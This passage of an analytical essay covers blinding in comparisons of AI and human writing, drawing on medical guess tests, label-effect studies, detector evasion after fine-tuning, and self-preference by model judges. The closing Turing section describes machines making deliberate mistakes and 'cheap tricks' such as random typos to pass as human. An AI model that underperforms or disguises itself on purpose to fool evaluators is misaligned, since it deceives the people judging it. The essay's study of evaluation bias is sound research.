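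The best possible judge is therefore right at least (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, and possibly far more often. If every model text scored exactly 0.60 and every human text 0.59, Δ would be only 0.01, but a judge who could perceive that difference would never be wrong. Quality can reveal the source even when the averages are equal. If people's essays were either superb or dreadful and the model's were always middling, a judge could identify the source of every essay.

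If nobody could guess the source better than chance, however much they knew about the two sources, TV would be 0, so Δ, the gap in average scores, would also be 0. If the best possible guesser were right 55% of the time, the gap could be at most 0.1.

This limit applies to the best possible guesser, and real judges may do worse. If a panel identifies the source correctly only 50% of the time, the two sources may still differ greatly in quality.

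### Knowing which source is better

The solicitor cannot tell who wrote the draft from her preference alone. She also has to know which source tends to write better drafts, and she has to learn that elsewhere, perhaps from using the model at work.

If she wrongly believes that her colleague is the better drafter, she will attribute the draft she prefers to him every time and be right in only 24 of the 100 pairs instead of 76, even though she reads just as carefully and notices the same differences. A judge who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 and has not revised it could easily make this mistake.

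Opposite beliefs can also cancel out. If half of a panel thinks the model writes better and the other half thinks people do, judges in one half might identify the source correctly 76% of the time and those in the other half 24%. The panel as a whole would then be right 50% of the time. An evaluator might conclude that the judges could not tell the texts apart, although every judge had a belief about the source of every text.

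### Guess tests and the blinding index

Some medical trials include a guess test, in which patients guess which treatment they received. In the version for texts, judges guess the source of each text, and researchers compare the guesses with the true sources.

A blinding index turns the answers into a single number. The most common one in medicine is Bang's, named after the statistician Heejung Bang. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, calculates it separately for each arm of a trial, meaning each group of patients who receive the same treatment. The formula simplifies to

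index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers,

where "all answers" includes any "don't know". The index is 1 if everyone is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone is wrong.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, apply it to a trial of acupuncture for chronic pelvic pain. Some patients received real acupuncture and the others a sham, an imitation of the procedure. Their guesses were as follows:

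| Arm | Guessed real | Guessed sham | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real acupuncture | 33 | 11 | (33 − 11)/44 = 0.50 |
| Sham acupuncture | 36 | 9 | (9 − 36)/45 = −0.60 |

Most patients thought they had real needles whichever treatment they received, so their answers gave almost no information about which one it was. Three-quarters of the patients with real needles thought so, as did an even larger share of the sham patients. The first row alone would suggest that the blinding had failed, because it shows only the patients with real needles.

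For this reason, Petroff and colleagues prefer to subtract the share who guessed "real" in the sham arm from the share who guessed "real" in the real arm. Those shares were 80% and 75%, which gives an index of −0.05, close to the ideal of 0. When nobody answers "don't know", this index equals the average of Bang's two indices.

Bang calls the acupuncture pattern "wishful thinking" and considers it and random guessing the two best outcomes. In one of Bang's simulated trials, the treatment did nothing, but patients who believed they had received it reported better results. With an index of 0.4 in one arm and −0.4 in the other, this belief was equally common in both arms and raised both averages by the same amount, so the trial correctly found no effect. With an index of 0.4 in both arms, the useless treatment appeared to produce an improvement of 0.16 standard deviations.

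"Don't know" answers weaken any index that counts them. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues are running, 29% of patients at one hospital gave this answer and 72% at another, although both followed the same protocol. The researchers think the difference came from how staff and patients talked to each other. They recommend leaving the option out and letting people who have no idea pick at random.

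Researchers often use 0.2 as a rough threshold. In *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, Cheon, Park and colleagues (2018) class an arm as "unblinded" at 0.2 or more and as "opposite guess" at −0.2 or less. Half of the 28 sets of acupuncture results they examined showed either random guessing in both arms or the wishful pattern.

When every judge makes a guess, the index is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 76% gives an index of 0.52, and an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2 gives Δ. So if a model outscores people by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, an informed judge can reach the threshold for "unblinded" from quality alone.

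### A leak or an effective drug?

A high index can mean either that the blinding failed or that the drug worked. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes two hypothetical patients who both guess correctly that they are taking a real antidepressant. One has noticed a dry mouth, a side effect, and the other feels much better. The dry mouth is a leak, a clue that reveals the treatment without being a benefit of it, while the improvement is the result the trial was meant to detect.

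Medical researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether testing the blinding in a trial is worthwhile. Under the 2001 version of the CONSORT guideline, researchers who had tested their blinding were supposed to report the results. In *Turning a blind eye* (2004), Dean Fergusson and colleagues found evidence on the success of blinding in only 7 of 97 trials from general medical journals, and five of those seven reported imperfect blinding.

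The statistician Stephen Senn thought they had misunderstood what blinding is for. In a letter also titled *Turning a blind eye*, Senn (2004) wrote that a successful trial should produce "unblinding through efficacy". If nobody can guess at the end who received the drug, it may have failed. This matches the result for scores, where perfect blinding was possible only if the two sources were equally good.

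David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, had a different objection, which Webster and colleagues describe. In a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for preventing strokes, the blinded clinicians largely separated the patients on one drug from those on the other, but got the names the wrong way round. They had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone was better, so they assumed that the patients who were doing well were taking it, when aspirin was actually more effective. Their guesses came from how the patients were doing and a mistaken belief about the drugs, so they were not evidence of whether the blinding had failed. Sackett concluded that researchers should not test blinding at all.

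Schulz, Altman and Moher agreed with the critics and removed the request from the next version of CONSORT. They explain in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (2010) that there was little evidence for the practice and that they doubted any such test could be valid. However, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* encourages researchers who run a test anyway to report the findings in full, with their limitations.

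Webster and colleagues accept that a guess test cannot show why people guessed correctly, but they don't think this makes it useless. They reply to Sackett that even mistaken hunches can bias the results, but only if they are more common in one arm than the other. The test helps to show whether that happened.

They also describe a trial of vitamin C for the common cold in which participants' guesses showed that the blinding had failed. The vitamin appeared to help, but its pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet. When the researchers looked only at participants who had not worked out which pill they were taking, the benefit disappeared.

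The sour taste is good evidence that participants could have identified the vitamin C, but the subgroup result does not prove that this explained the whole effect. Someone whose cold passed quickly had a reason to guess vitamin C, whatever the pill tasted like. Dividing participants by their guesses therefore partly divides them by how well they recovered, which could hide a real benefit.

Asking patients earlier which treatment they think they received avoids some of this problem. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking soon after treatment, before it has had time to work, because a correct guess then is more likely to come from a leak in the blinding. This is hard to do with texts, because a judge takes in an essay's style and substance at the same time.

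Webster and colleagues would also ask people why they guessed as they did, which also works for texts. A judge's answer can point to a leak, such as a stock phrase, or to quality, such as a sound argument, but people do not always know their own reasons. An evaluator could also look separately at pairs in which the judge rated both texts as equally good. Perceived quality gives the judge no reason to choose either text in these pairs, so correct guesses in well over half of them would point to style or some other leak.

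The dispute is now especially active in research on psychedelic drugs, whose immediate effects are hard to miss. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 trials, fewer than a third of which had checked their blinding. Patients and investigators often guessed the treatment correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration added to the debate in 2024 by rejecting an application to use the drug MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* points out that randomisation still shows that the treatment as a whole caused the difference between the trial arms. It remains unclear how much of that difference came from the compound and how much from the hopes of patients who knew they had taken it. A benefit that depends on hope may not last, or may not appear in patients who expect less.

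### CaBot and the physicians who guessed wrong

A comparison of a model with medical experts produced guesses much like those of Sackett's clinicians. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that discusses difficult medical cases. It imitates the case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert physician works through a patient's symptoms and test results, weighs the possible diagnoses and argues for one.

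Five internal medicine physicians read 31 pairs of written discussions, each with one text from CaBot and one from the journal's expert, in random order. The physicians named the source correctly for 16 of the 62 texts (26%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). For 22 of the pairs, they then rated both texts on the quality of the diagnosis, the reasons given for it, the citations and how engaging the text would be for a learner. They rated CaBot's texts higher on all four.

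With 16 right answers and 46 wrong ones, the blinding index is (16 − 46)/62 = −0.48. The wrong answers include one case that a physician marked as unsure, and counting it as "don't know" would barely change the result.

The physicians could tell CaBot's discussions from the experts', but they usually attributed them to the wrong source. They gave 16 correct answers, whereas guessing would have produced about 31, so their answers did depend on who had written the text. Reversing every answer would have made about three-quarters of them correct. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians were "unable to distinguish" the two kinds of text, but most of the physicians were unblinded, like the Czech readers who were consistently wrong.

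CaBot's index of −0.48 covers both sources together, while the acupuncture trial's similar index of −0.60 covers only the sham arm. The acupuncture patients mostly gave the same answer in both arms, so a positive index in the other arm offset the negative one. CaBot's index has no second index to offset it, so it means something different from the −0.60.

Medical researchers sometimes make the same mistake about guesses that are worse than chance. Wilsey and colleagues describe a trial comparing nabilone, a synthetic cannabinoid, with another drug that makes patients drowsy. Only 41% of patients correctly identified the period when they took nabilone, and 29% the period when they took the other drug. The researchers considered the blinding intact because both figures were below 50%. Unless many patients answered "don't know", the 29% figure suggests they noticed a difference and misread it.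 A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, generally treats any index of 0.30 or less as successful blinding, a threshold CaBot would easily meet. An older measure, the James index, gives its best score when every guess is wrong, which Petroff and colleagues count among its main faults.

The simplest explanation for the CaBot result is that the physicians expected the expert to write the better discussion, so they attributed the text they preferred, usually CaBot's, to the expert. If they did this in every pair, 26% correct answers would mean that they preferred CaBot's text 74% of the time. By the bell-curve formula, that corresponds to a gap in quality of about 0.9 standard deviations.

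Style may also have misled them. The researchers gave CaBot's underlying model, OpenAI's o3, two similar discussions from the journal and told it to copy their style, avoid bullet points, and leave out introductions and conclusions. They also refined the system on nine other cases with feedback from physicians. This could have removed the features that the physicians associated with AI, while the journal's formal prose may have seemed machine-like. Hiding those features would by itself only push accuracy towards 50%. For accuracy to fall to 26%, the physicians must also have mistaken features of the experts' writing for signs of a machine.

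The physicians' comments fit both explanations. One physician praised a CaBot text for "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history". The first reason is about style and the other two are about quality. The same physician thought the expert's text had "AI speech patterns".

Chance is a less likely explanation, although the 62 answers are weaker evidence than they appear. A physician who calls one text in a pair human will normally call the other AI, so each pair effectively gives only one answer. With 8 of 31 pairs correct, the confidence interval widens to between 14% and 43%, which still excludes 50%. A bigger concern is that only five physicians took part. If one or two of them had a firm but mistaken idea of how AI writes and judged many of the pairs, they could account for much of the result, and another five physicians might have done quite differently.

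The physicians guessed the source before they rated the texts, so another possibility is that some rated CaBot's texts higher because they had just decided a person wrote them. To separate this from the first explanation, researchers would need to collect the ratings before mentioning AI, then check for each pair whether the text each physician rated higher was also the one they called human.

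## How a belief about the source changes the score

In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said how far they agreed with it. They were less likely to agree with justifications they attributed to a model, regardless of the true source. As in the CaBot study, it is hard to tell whether the guess about the source changed the rating or followed from it.

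This may be prejudice against machines, but disagreeing with an argument could also lead people to attribute it to a model. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, such as counting the lives a choice would save, and the researchers suggest that people may expect AI to reason like that.

Researchers can measure how a belief about the source changes a score by giving the same text to two groups of readers, telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a model did. Because both groups read the same text, any difference between their average scores beyond chance comes from what they were told. The label effect is the change in score caused by believing that a model, rather than a person, wrote the text. It is negative if readers give lower scores when they believe a model wrote the text.

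### The same text under different labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story 99 times in different styles. In the story, a man argues with another passenger on a bus and later gets fashion advice from a friend. The researchers took thirty of the versions in English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney. They gave GPT-4 the plainest version and had it rewrite the story in each style from a one-line instruction.

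The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, saw Queneau's passage beside GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. One group saw no labels and no mention of AI in its instructions. A second group saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name.

People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Swapping the true labels therefore raised how often people chose the same passages by 13.7 percentage points. When models judged the passages, the swap raised how often they chose GPT-4's by 34.3 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

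Queneau's fame might explain part of the result. Haverals and Martin checked this by repeating the experiment with plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The shifts were similar in size. But only models took part in these repeats, so fame may still account for some of the 13.7 points among people.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, used more ordinary writing. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 rephrased the openings of Wikipedia articles, summarised news stories and argued for a given position. The researchers paired each result with a human version from an existing dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer summary or the argument that better supported the position. The researchers collected 1,800 answers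 for each task under each kind of labelling.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the model's text in each study. The last column is the difference in that share between swapped and true labels.

| Task and judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau's styles, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Queneau's styles, models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
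| Rephrasing, people | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries, people | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion, people | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

In every row, the text labelled as human won more often than the other, although people's slight preference for Queneau under his own name could be chance. The shift in Zhu and colleagues' study was more than twice as large as the one among people in the Queneau study. Their workers may have relied more on the label because competent summaries by a person and a model can be nearly interchangeable, which leaves the label as the most obvious difference.

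Zhu and colleagues conclude that the workers could not tell the two sources apart. That holds for rephrasing and persuasion, where about half the guesses were right, but 56.9% were right for summaries, which is unlikely to happen by chance with 1,800 answers. Even in the condition without labels, the workers had to guess which text was human before choosing the one they preferred, so they already had a belief about the source when they chose.

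### One story at a time

Labeling one text in a pair "human" and the other "AI" may lead a judge to compare the authors. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University avoided this in *Bot or not* (2026) by giving each reader a single story. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the study used 1,682 adults and six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Some readers received a false label.

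The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories as higher in quality and more absorbing than human ones. Readers also rated stories higher on both measures when they thought a person had written them. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories labelled as human. Comparing only correctly labelled stories would therefore have underestimated ChatGPT's lead.

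Other experiments with stories found an effect in the same direction. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes one in which readers rated a story poorly if they believed AI had written it, even when a person had. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* summarises the largest set of results, from sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. The researchers looked for conditions that would reduce the penalty for an AI label and found it hard to remove.

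In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a story, labelled as written by either a human or AI. They asked each person to rate it, and how much money and work they would give up to read the rest. Readers rated the story lower under the AI label, but they would spend as much time and money to finish it (Johnson, 2025, *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*). Some of the label's effect on ratings may therefore reflect readers' opinions of AI rather than how much they enjoyed the story.

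It is also unclear whether the AI label lowers the score or the human label raises it. An experiment that compares only the two labels cannot separate these effects, because it has no unlabelled text as a baseline. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023) attributes the bias in judgements of persuasive writing to a liking for human work. In the Queneau experiment, people's choices shifted from the unlabelled result by similar amounts, down 7.5 points with true labels and up 6.2 with swapped ones. But both labels changed at once, so either a bonus for text labelled human or a penalty for text labelled AI could have produced these shifts. The distinction doesn't affect a comparison between the two sources, since the gap changes by the same amount either way.

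*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (2024) shows how the same bias can widen one gap and narrow another. Participants read personal stories and reported how much empathy they felt. When ChatGPT's stories came from a stored collection, they averaged 3.83 and people's averaged 4.01. Telling participants who wrote each story widened the gap, with averages of 3.61 for ChatGPT and 4.10 for people. When ChatGPT instead wrote a new story in response to each participant's own, its stories averaged 4.30 and people's averaged 3.96. Disclosure reduced those averages to 4.02 and 3.93, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Overall, disclosure shifted the gap in people's favor by 0.31 points in the first comparison and 0.25 in the second.

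### From a label effect to a biased comparison

Judges in a blinded comparison see no source labels, but those who guess the source may score a text as if it were labeled. How much this distorts the result depends on how much a label changes scores and on which texts the judges attribute to a model.

Suppose that the model's texts would average m, and people's texts h, if the judges had no beliefs about the source. The gap would then be T = m − h. Now suppose that believing a text came from a model changes its score by b. If judges believe this about a share p of the model's texts, those texts will average m + bp. If they wrongly believe it about a share q of the human texts, those will average h + bq. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the gap that the evaluator observes:

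D = (m + bp) − (h + bq) = T + b(p − q).

In this example, judges score texts from 1 to 7. The model's texts are better by half a point (T = 0.5), and judges take off 0.8 points when they think a model wrote the text (b = −0.8). Both numbers are invented. The first two rows below use the rates at which Russell and colleagues' expert and non-expert readers flagged model and human articles as model-written. The third is based on the CaBot physicians, who identified the source of 26% of the texts correctly, and assumes that they were equally accurate for both sources.

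| Judges | p | q | b(p − q) | Observed gap D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.927 | 0.040 | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| Non-experts | 0.567 | 0.517 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Judges who guess the wrong way round | 0.26 | 0.74 | +0.38 | 0.88 |

The non-experts' result is close to the truth, even though they attributed more than half of all the texts to a model, because their suspicion lowered both averages by nearly the same amount. The experts, who read far more perceptively, would wrongly report that people write better than the model. Judges who mistake the model's texts for human ones, and human texts for the model's, score the model too high and people too low, which makes the model's lead look almost twice as large as it is.

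The term p − q is the blinding index that Petroff and colleagues recommend. With these invented values, the observed gap reaches zero when the index is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If half the texts come from each source, judges at that index identify the source correctly about 81% of the time. A panel that identifies sources more accurately than that would rank the worse writer first.

The formula assumes that b is the same for every judge and every text. But a judge who believes a model wrote the text might take off more for a moving poem than for a dull summary, or might mark down only texts that were already weak. The formula also treats belief as all or nothing, though a judge who vaguely suspects a model may take off less than one who is certain. T is the gap these judges would report if they had no beliefs about the source, so it includes their taste for tidy paragraphs or long answers as well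 as differences in quality.

The formula doesn't depend on why judges formed their beliefs, so b(p − q) is the same whether they recognised the model by the quality of its work or by its punctuation. But the reason matters when estimating b. Comparing the scores of texts that judges attributed to a model with the scores of the rest mixes the effect of the belief with the effect of whatever quality led to it. Garcia and colleagues' study has this problem, which experiments with assigned labels avoid.

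Zhu and colleagues' figures for summaries allow a rough check on whether a guess made without labels affects judges as a label does. If everyone believes the labels, true labels correspond to p − q = 1 and swapped labels to p − q = −1. The label effect should cancel out halfway between the two results, at a model share of 57.9%, which is why some designs assign labels at random. True labels lowered the share by 18.7 points from that midpoint, and swapped labels raised it by the same amount. Without labels, workers were right 56.9% of the time, so p − q was 0.569 − 0.431 = 0.138. If their guesses affected them as much as labels did, the model's share should have fallen by 0.138 × 18.7, or about 2.6 points, to 55.3%. The actual share was 55.0%. The agreement is encouraging, but a fall of two or three points could still be chance, and these workers had just been asked which text they thought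 was human. A judge with only a passing suspicion may be less affected.

### Fine-tuned models and trained readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to a real blinded comparison of good writers, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual American degree in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions.

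The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, at a median cost of $81 each. Readers then compared a human excerpt with a model's, both unlabeled, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 of the MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated people recruited through the website Prolific.

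Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which here are the odds of choosing the model's excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favours the model. The ratios make preferences look stronger than the percentages do. If readers choose the model's excerpt 74% of the time, the odds are about 2.8 to 1 for it and 1 to 2.8 for the human excerpt, so the ratio is about 8. The win rates in the table are calculated from the ratios using this relationship.

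| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio (95% interval) | Win rate | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio (95% interval) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69 to 14.2) | 74% |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16 to 3.02) | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03 to 21.28) | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 (1.53 to 2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41 to 6.66) | 70% |

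The trained readers strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human writing. General readers never preferred the human excerpts for style or quality. They also agreed very little with each other about the prompted excerpts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality, compared with 0.58 and 0.41 for the trained readers. The fine-tuned model won most of its style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors and most of its quality comparisons for 28, so its results did not depend on a few easily imitated authors.

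Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for software to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and none, respectively. Neither detector flagged any human excerpts.

Trained readers may have recognised the prompted excerpts as AI, marked them down for it, and stopped once they could no longer tell, though these facts alone don't prove it. One result seems to support this explanation. Trained readers' odds of choosing a prompted excerpt on style fell by a factor of 6.3 from the bottom to the top of Pangram's scale, and their odds on quality fell by somewhat more. After fine-tuning, this relationship largely disappeared.

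Pangram's score comes from a detection program, and the readers did not see it. The features a detector picks up can also be faults in the writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third accounts for. Before fine-tuning, measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection and trained readers' preferences. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

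A reader can dislike a cliché without wondering who wrote it, so the 16.4% may be a direct response to style, a penalty for suspected AI, or some of each. The remaining 83.6% is no easier to assign, because it could come from a guess about the source or from weaknesses missing from the researchers' list of features, such as a scene with nothing at stake. The 1.3% figure is also less informative than it looks, because once Pangram rated nearly all the excerpts as human, its scores had little variation left to explain.

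The reversal therefore cannot be attributed to better blinding alone. Fine-tuning removed cues to the source, which would have brought p closer to q, but it also changed the writing itself, which would have changed T. The experiment gives the observed gap before and after fine-tuning, and many combinations of T and b(p − q) fit both values. In addition, three models wrote the prompted excerpts, while only ChatGPT wrote the fine-tuned ones, and it did so for fewer authors.

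The general readers' results suggest that much of the change came from the writing itself. These readers did not penalize detectable text even before fine-tuning, so better blinding had little or no bias to remove. Yet the model's win rate among them rose from 51% to 80% on style and from 57% to 70% on quality. They were apparently responding to a better imitation, which training on an author's complete works should produce.

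The trained readers' preferences shifted more, by about 45 points on style and 31 on quality. The larger shift could reflect a penalty for seeming to be AI, which fine-tuning removed. As professional writers who had competed against the models, these readers had more reason than most to think poorly of AI. But they may also mind clichés more because they have taught themselves to cut them. Showing them the same fine-tuned excerpt with and without an "AI" label would separate these explanations. If they liked it less with the label, the drop would measure the label's effect on writing they otherwise admire.

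### Model judges and their own writing

A language model acting as a judge may favour its own work, a bias researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because when a model ranks its own answer first, that answer may be the best.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. The models then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing names, and were told not to infer which model had written which. To control for quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is two places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. The average was almost the same, at 1.26, when the models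 were given no scoring criteria and were asked only for a ranking.

Counting how often a model ranks its own answer above a competitor's would have missed some of this bias. Qwen 3.5 122B did so in only 30.2% of comparisons, but it still favored its own answers, because the other judges ranked them even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer higher in 99.4% of comparisons, and the other judges mostly agreed that its answers were the best. Its bias was 0.97 places, against 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't make Opus the more impartial judge. The others already placed its answers about second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place.

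*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion between quality and bias in a study of four families of older, openly available models. When judging its own family, each model saw only answers from a model of a different size. A common measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked neutral. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. The average across the four families was 6.7 points.

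Two researchers in language processing also judged a sample of the same pairs without knowing the sources. Taking their verdicts into account did not shrink the effect, as it should have if the model judges had favoured related models only when those models' answers were better. However, the two researchers agreed on only about two-thirds of the items, so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality.

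A judge can have this bias without any belief about who wrote the text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and in Awuni and colleagues' study, each piece of a related model's writing was about twice as predictable to the judges as a piece of another model's. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. The researchers treat this figure as descriptive, not as proof of a cause, but it suggests that much of the bias may be a preference for familiar phrasing. That preference would be part of T in the formula. Hiding names does not reduce it, and changing the judge's belief about the source wouldn't either.

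Other researchers doubt that models favor their own writing much once quality is taken into account. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite an argument that strong models prefer their own answers largely because those answers are better, and an estimate that almost 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about hard questions. Their own experiment removed style altogether by having ten models choose story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 ingredients and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

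Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly all the other judges scored Kimi's selections highly too. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, because at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion fell on two adjacent scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

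This null result is compatible with the positive ones. Ansari's and Awuni's judges read full answers in a model's own words, while Chae's read sentences that none of them had composed. Self-preference may depend on wording and disappear when every model has to use the same words. Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation, since each model has typical choices and should have found its own selections familiar. A program could indeed identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But a familiar choice of plot is not the same as familiar phrasing, so the experiment doesn't rule out that judges prefer phrasing they find familiar.

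Chae and colleagues matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally and showed the judge each one twice, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, while the true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges shifted in that direction. Most both raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second, but GPT-5.5 only lowered them and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

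Ansari and colleagues also printed each model's name above its answer for 200 of the medical questions. The labels were always true, and they slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The researchers infer that the judges were responding mainly to the text itself rather than to knowledge of who wrote it. That is plausible, but the names would also have changed little if the judges had already recognised their own answers. Desai and colleagues found that some newer models can name the company behind a text almost every time. Swapping the names would help decide between these explanations, because a judge that relied on the name would then favour a competitor's answer.

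The wording of a label may also matter. A judge can tell from the label "your own selection" that the work is its own, but it can tell this from a product name only if it recognizes the name as its own. A product name also carries the product's reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, including when Gemini was the judge.

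A model judge might favour text like its own in a blinded comparison, yet mark the same text down when told that a machine wrote it. In their second experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge Queneau-style stories written by the same 14 models. The judges chose a story 25.8 points more often on average when it was labelled as human-written, whichever model had actually written it.

A label can also raise some scores and lower others. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a common style. Judges gave proposals labelled as their own 0.24 points more out of 10 for novelty and 0.12 points less for feasibility.

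## Turing-style tests, where being too good is a giveaway

In a Turing-style test, an interrogator questions two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and guesses which is human. The machine wins if the interrogator picks it.

In a Turing-style test, unusually good work can reveal that a model wrote it. When a solicitor scores a model's tenancy agreement for quality, a clever clause that no colleague would have thought of raises the score. If she instead had to say which draft a colleague wrote, the same clause would suggest that the draft came from the model. Work that is worse than people's can also reveal its source, so a model has the best chance of passing if it writes about as well as people do.

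### Turing's deliberate mistakes

In 1950, Turing considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one by giving it arithmetic problems. He agreed that "deadly accuracy" would unmask a machine that answered correctly, but replied that a machine programmed for the imitation game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator.

A sample conversation earlier in the paper contains such a mistake, though Turing does not point it out. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721, so the witness apparently forgot to carry a one into the hundreds column, as a person might. The same witness declines to write a sonnet, saying "I never could write poetry".

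Turing also admitted that the game was weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, yet nobody would conclude that he could not think. A machine might likewise think in its own way and fail to pass for a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that the objection would not matter if a machine succeeded. On this view, success is evidence of intelligence even though failure shows very little.

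### A Shakespeare expert and a whimsical program

The first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for humanlike chatbots, took place in Boston in 1991. Shieber, who was a referee, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. Each program or person discussed a single topic, and the rules forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

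Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, talked about Shakespeare. Shieber counted three judges who took her for a computer, while the organiser, Robert Epstein, counted two. At least one judge reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Its creator, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its frequent nonsense could pass for whimsy. Shieber complained that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks", including random typing errors. PARRY, an older program, was similarly helped by playing a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its transcripts alongside those of real patients did no better than chance at picking it out, perhaps because they expected evasive and disconnected answers from someone with paranoia.

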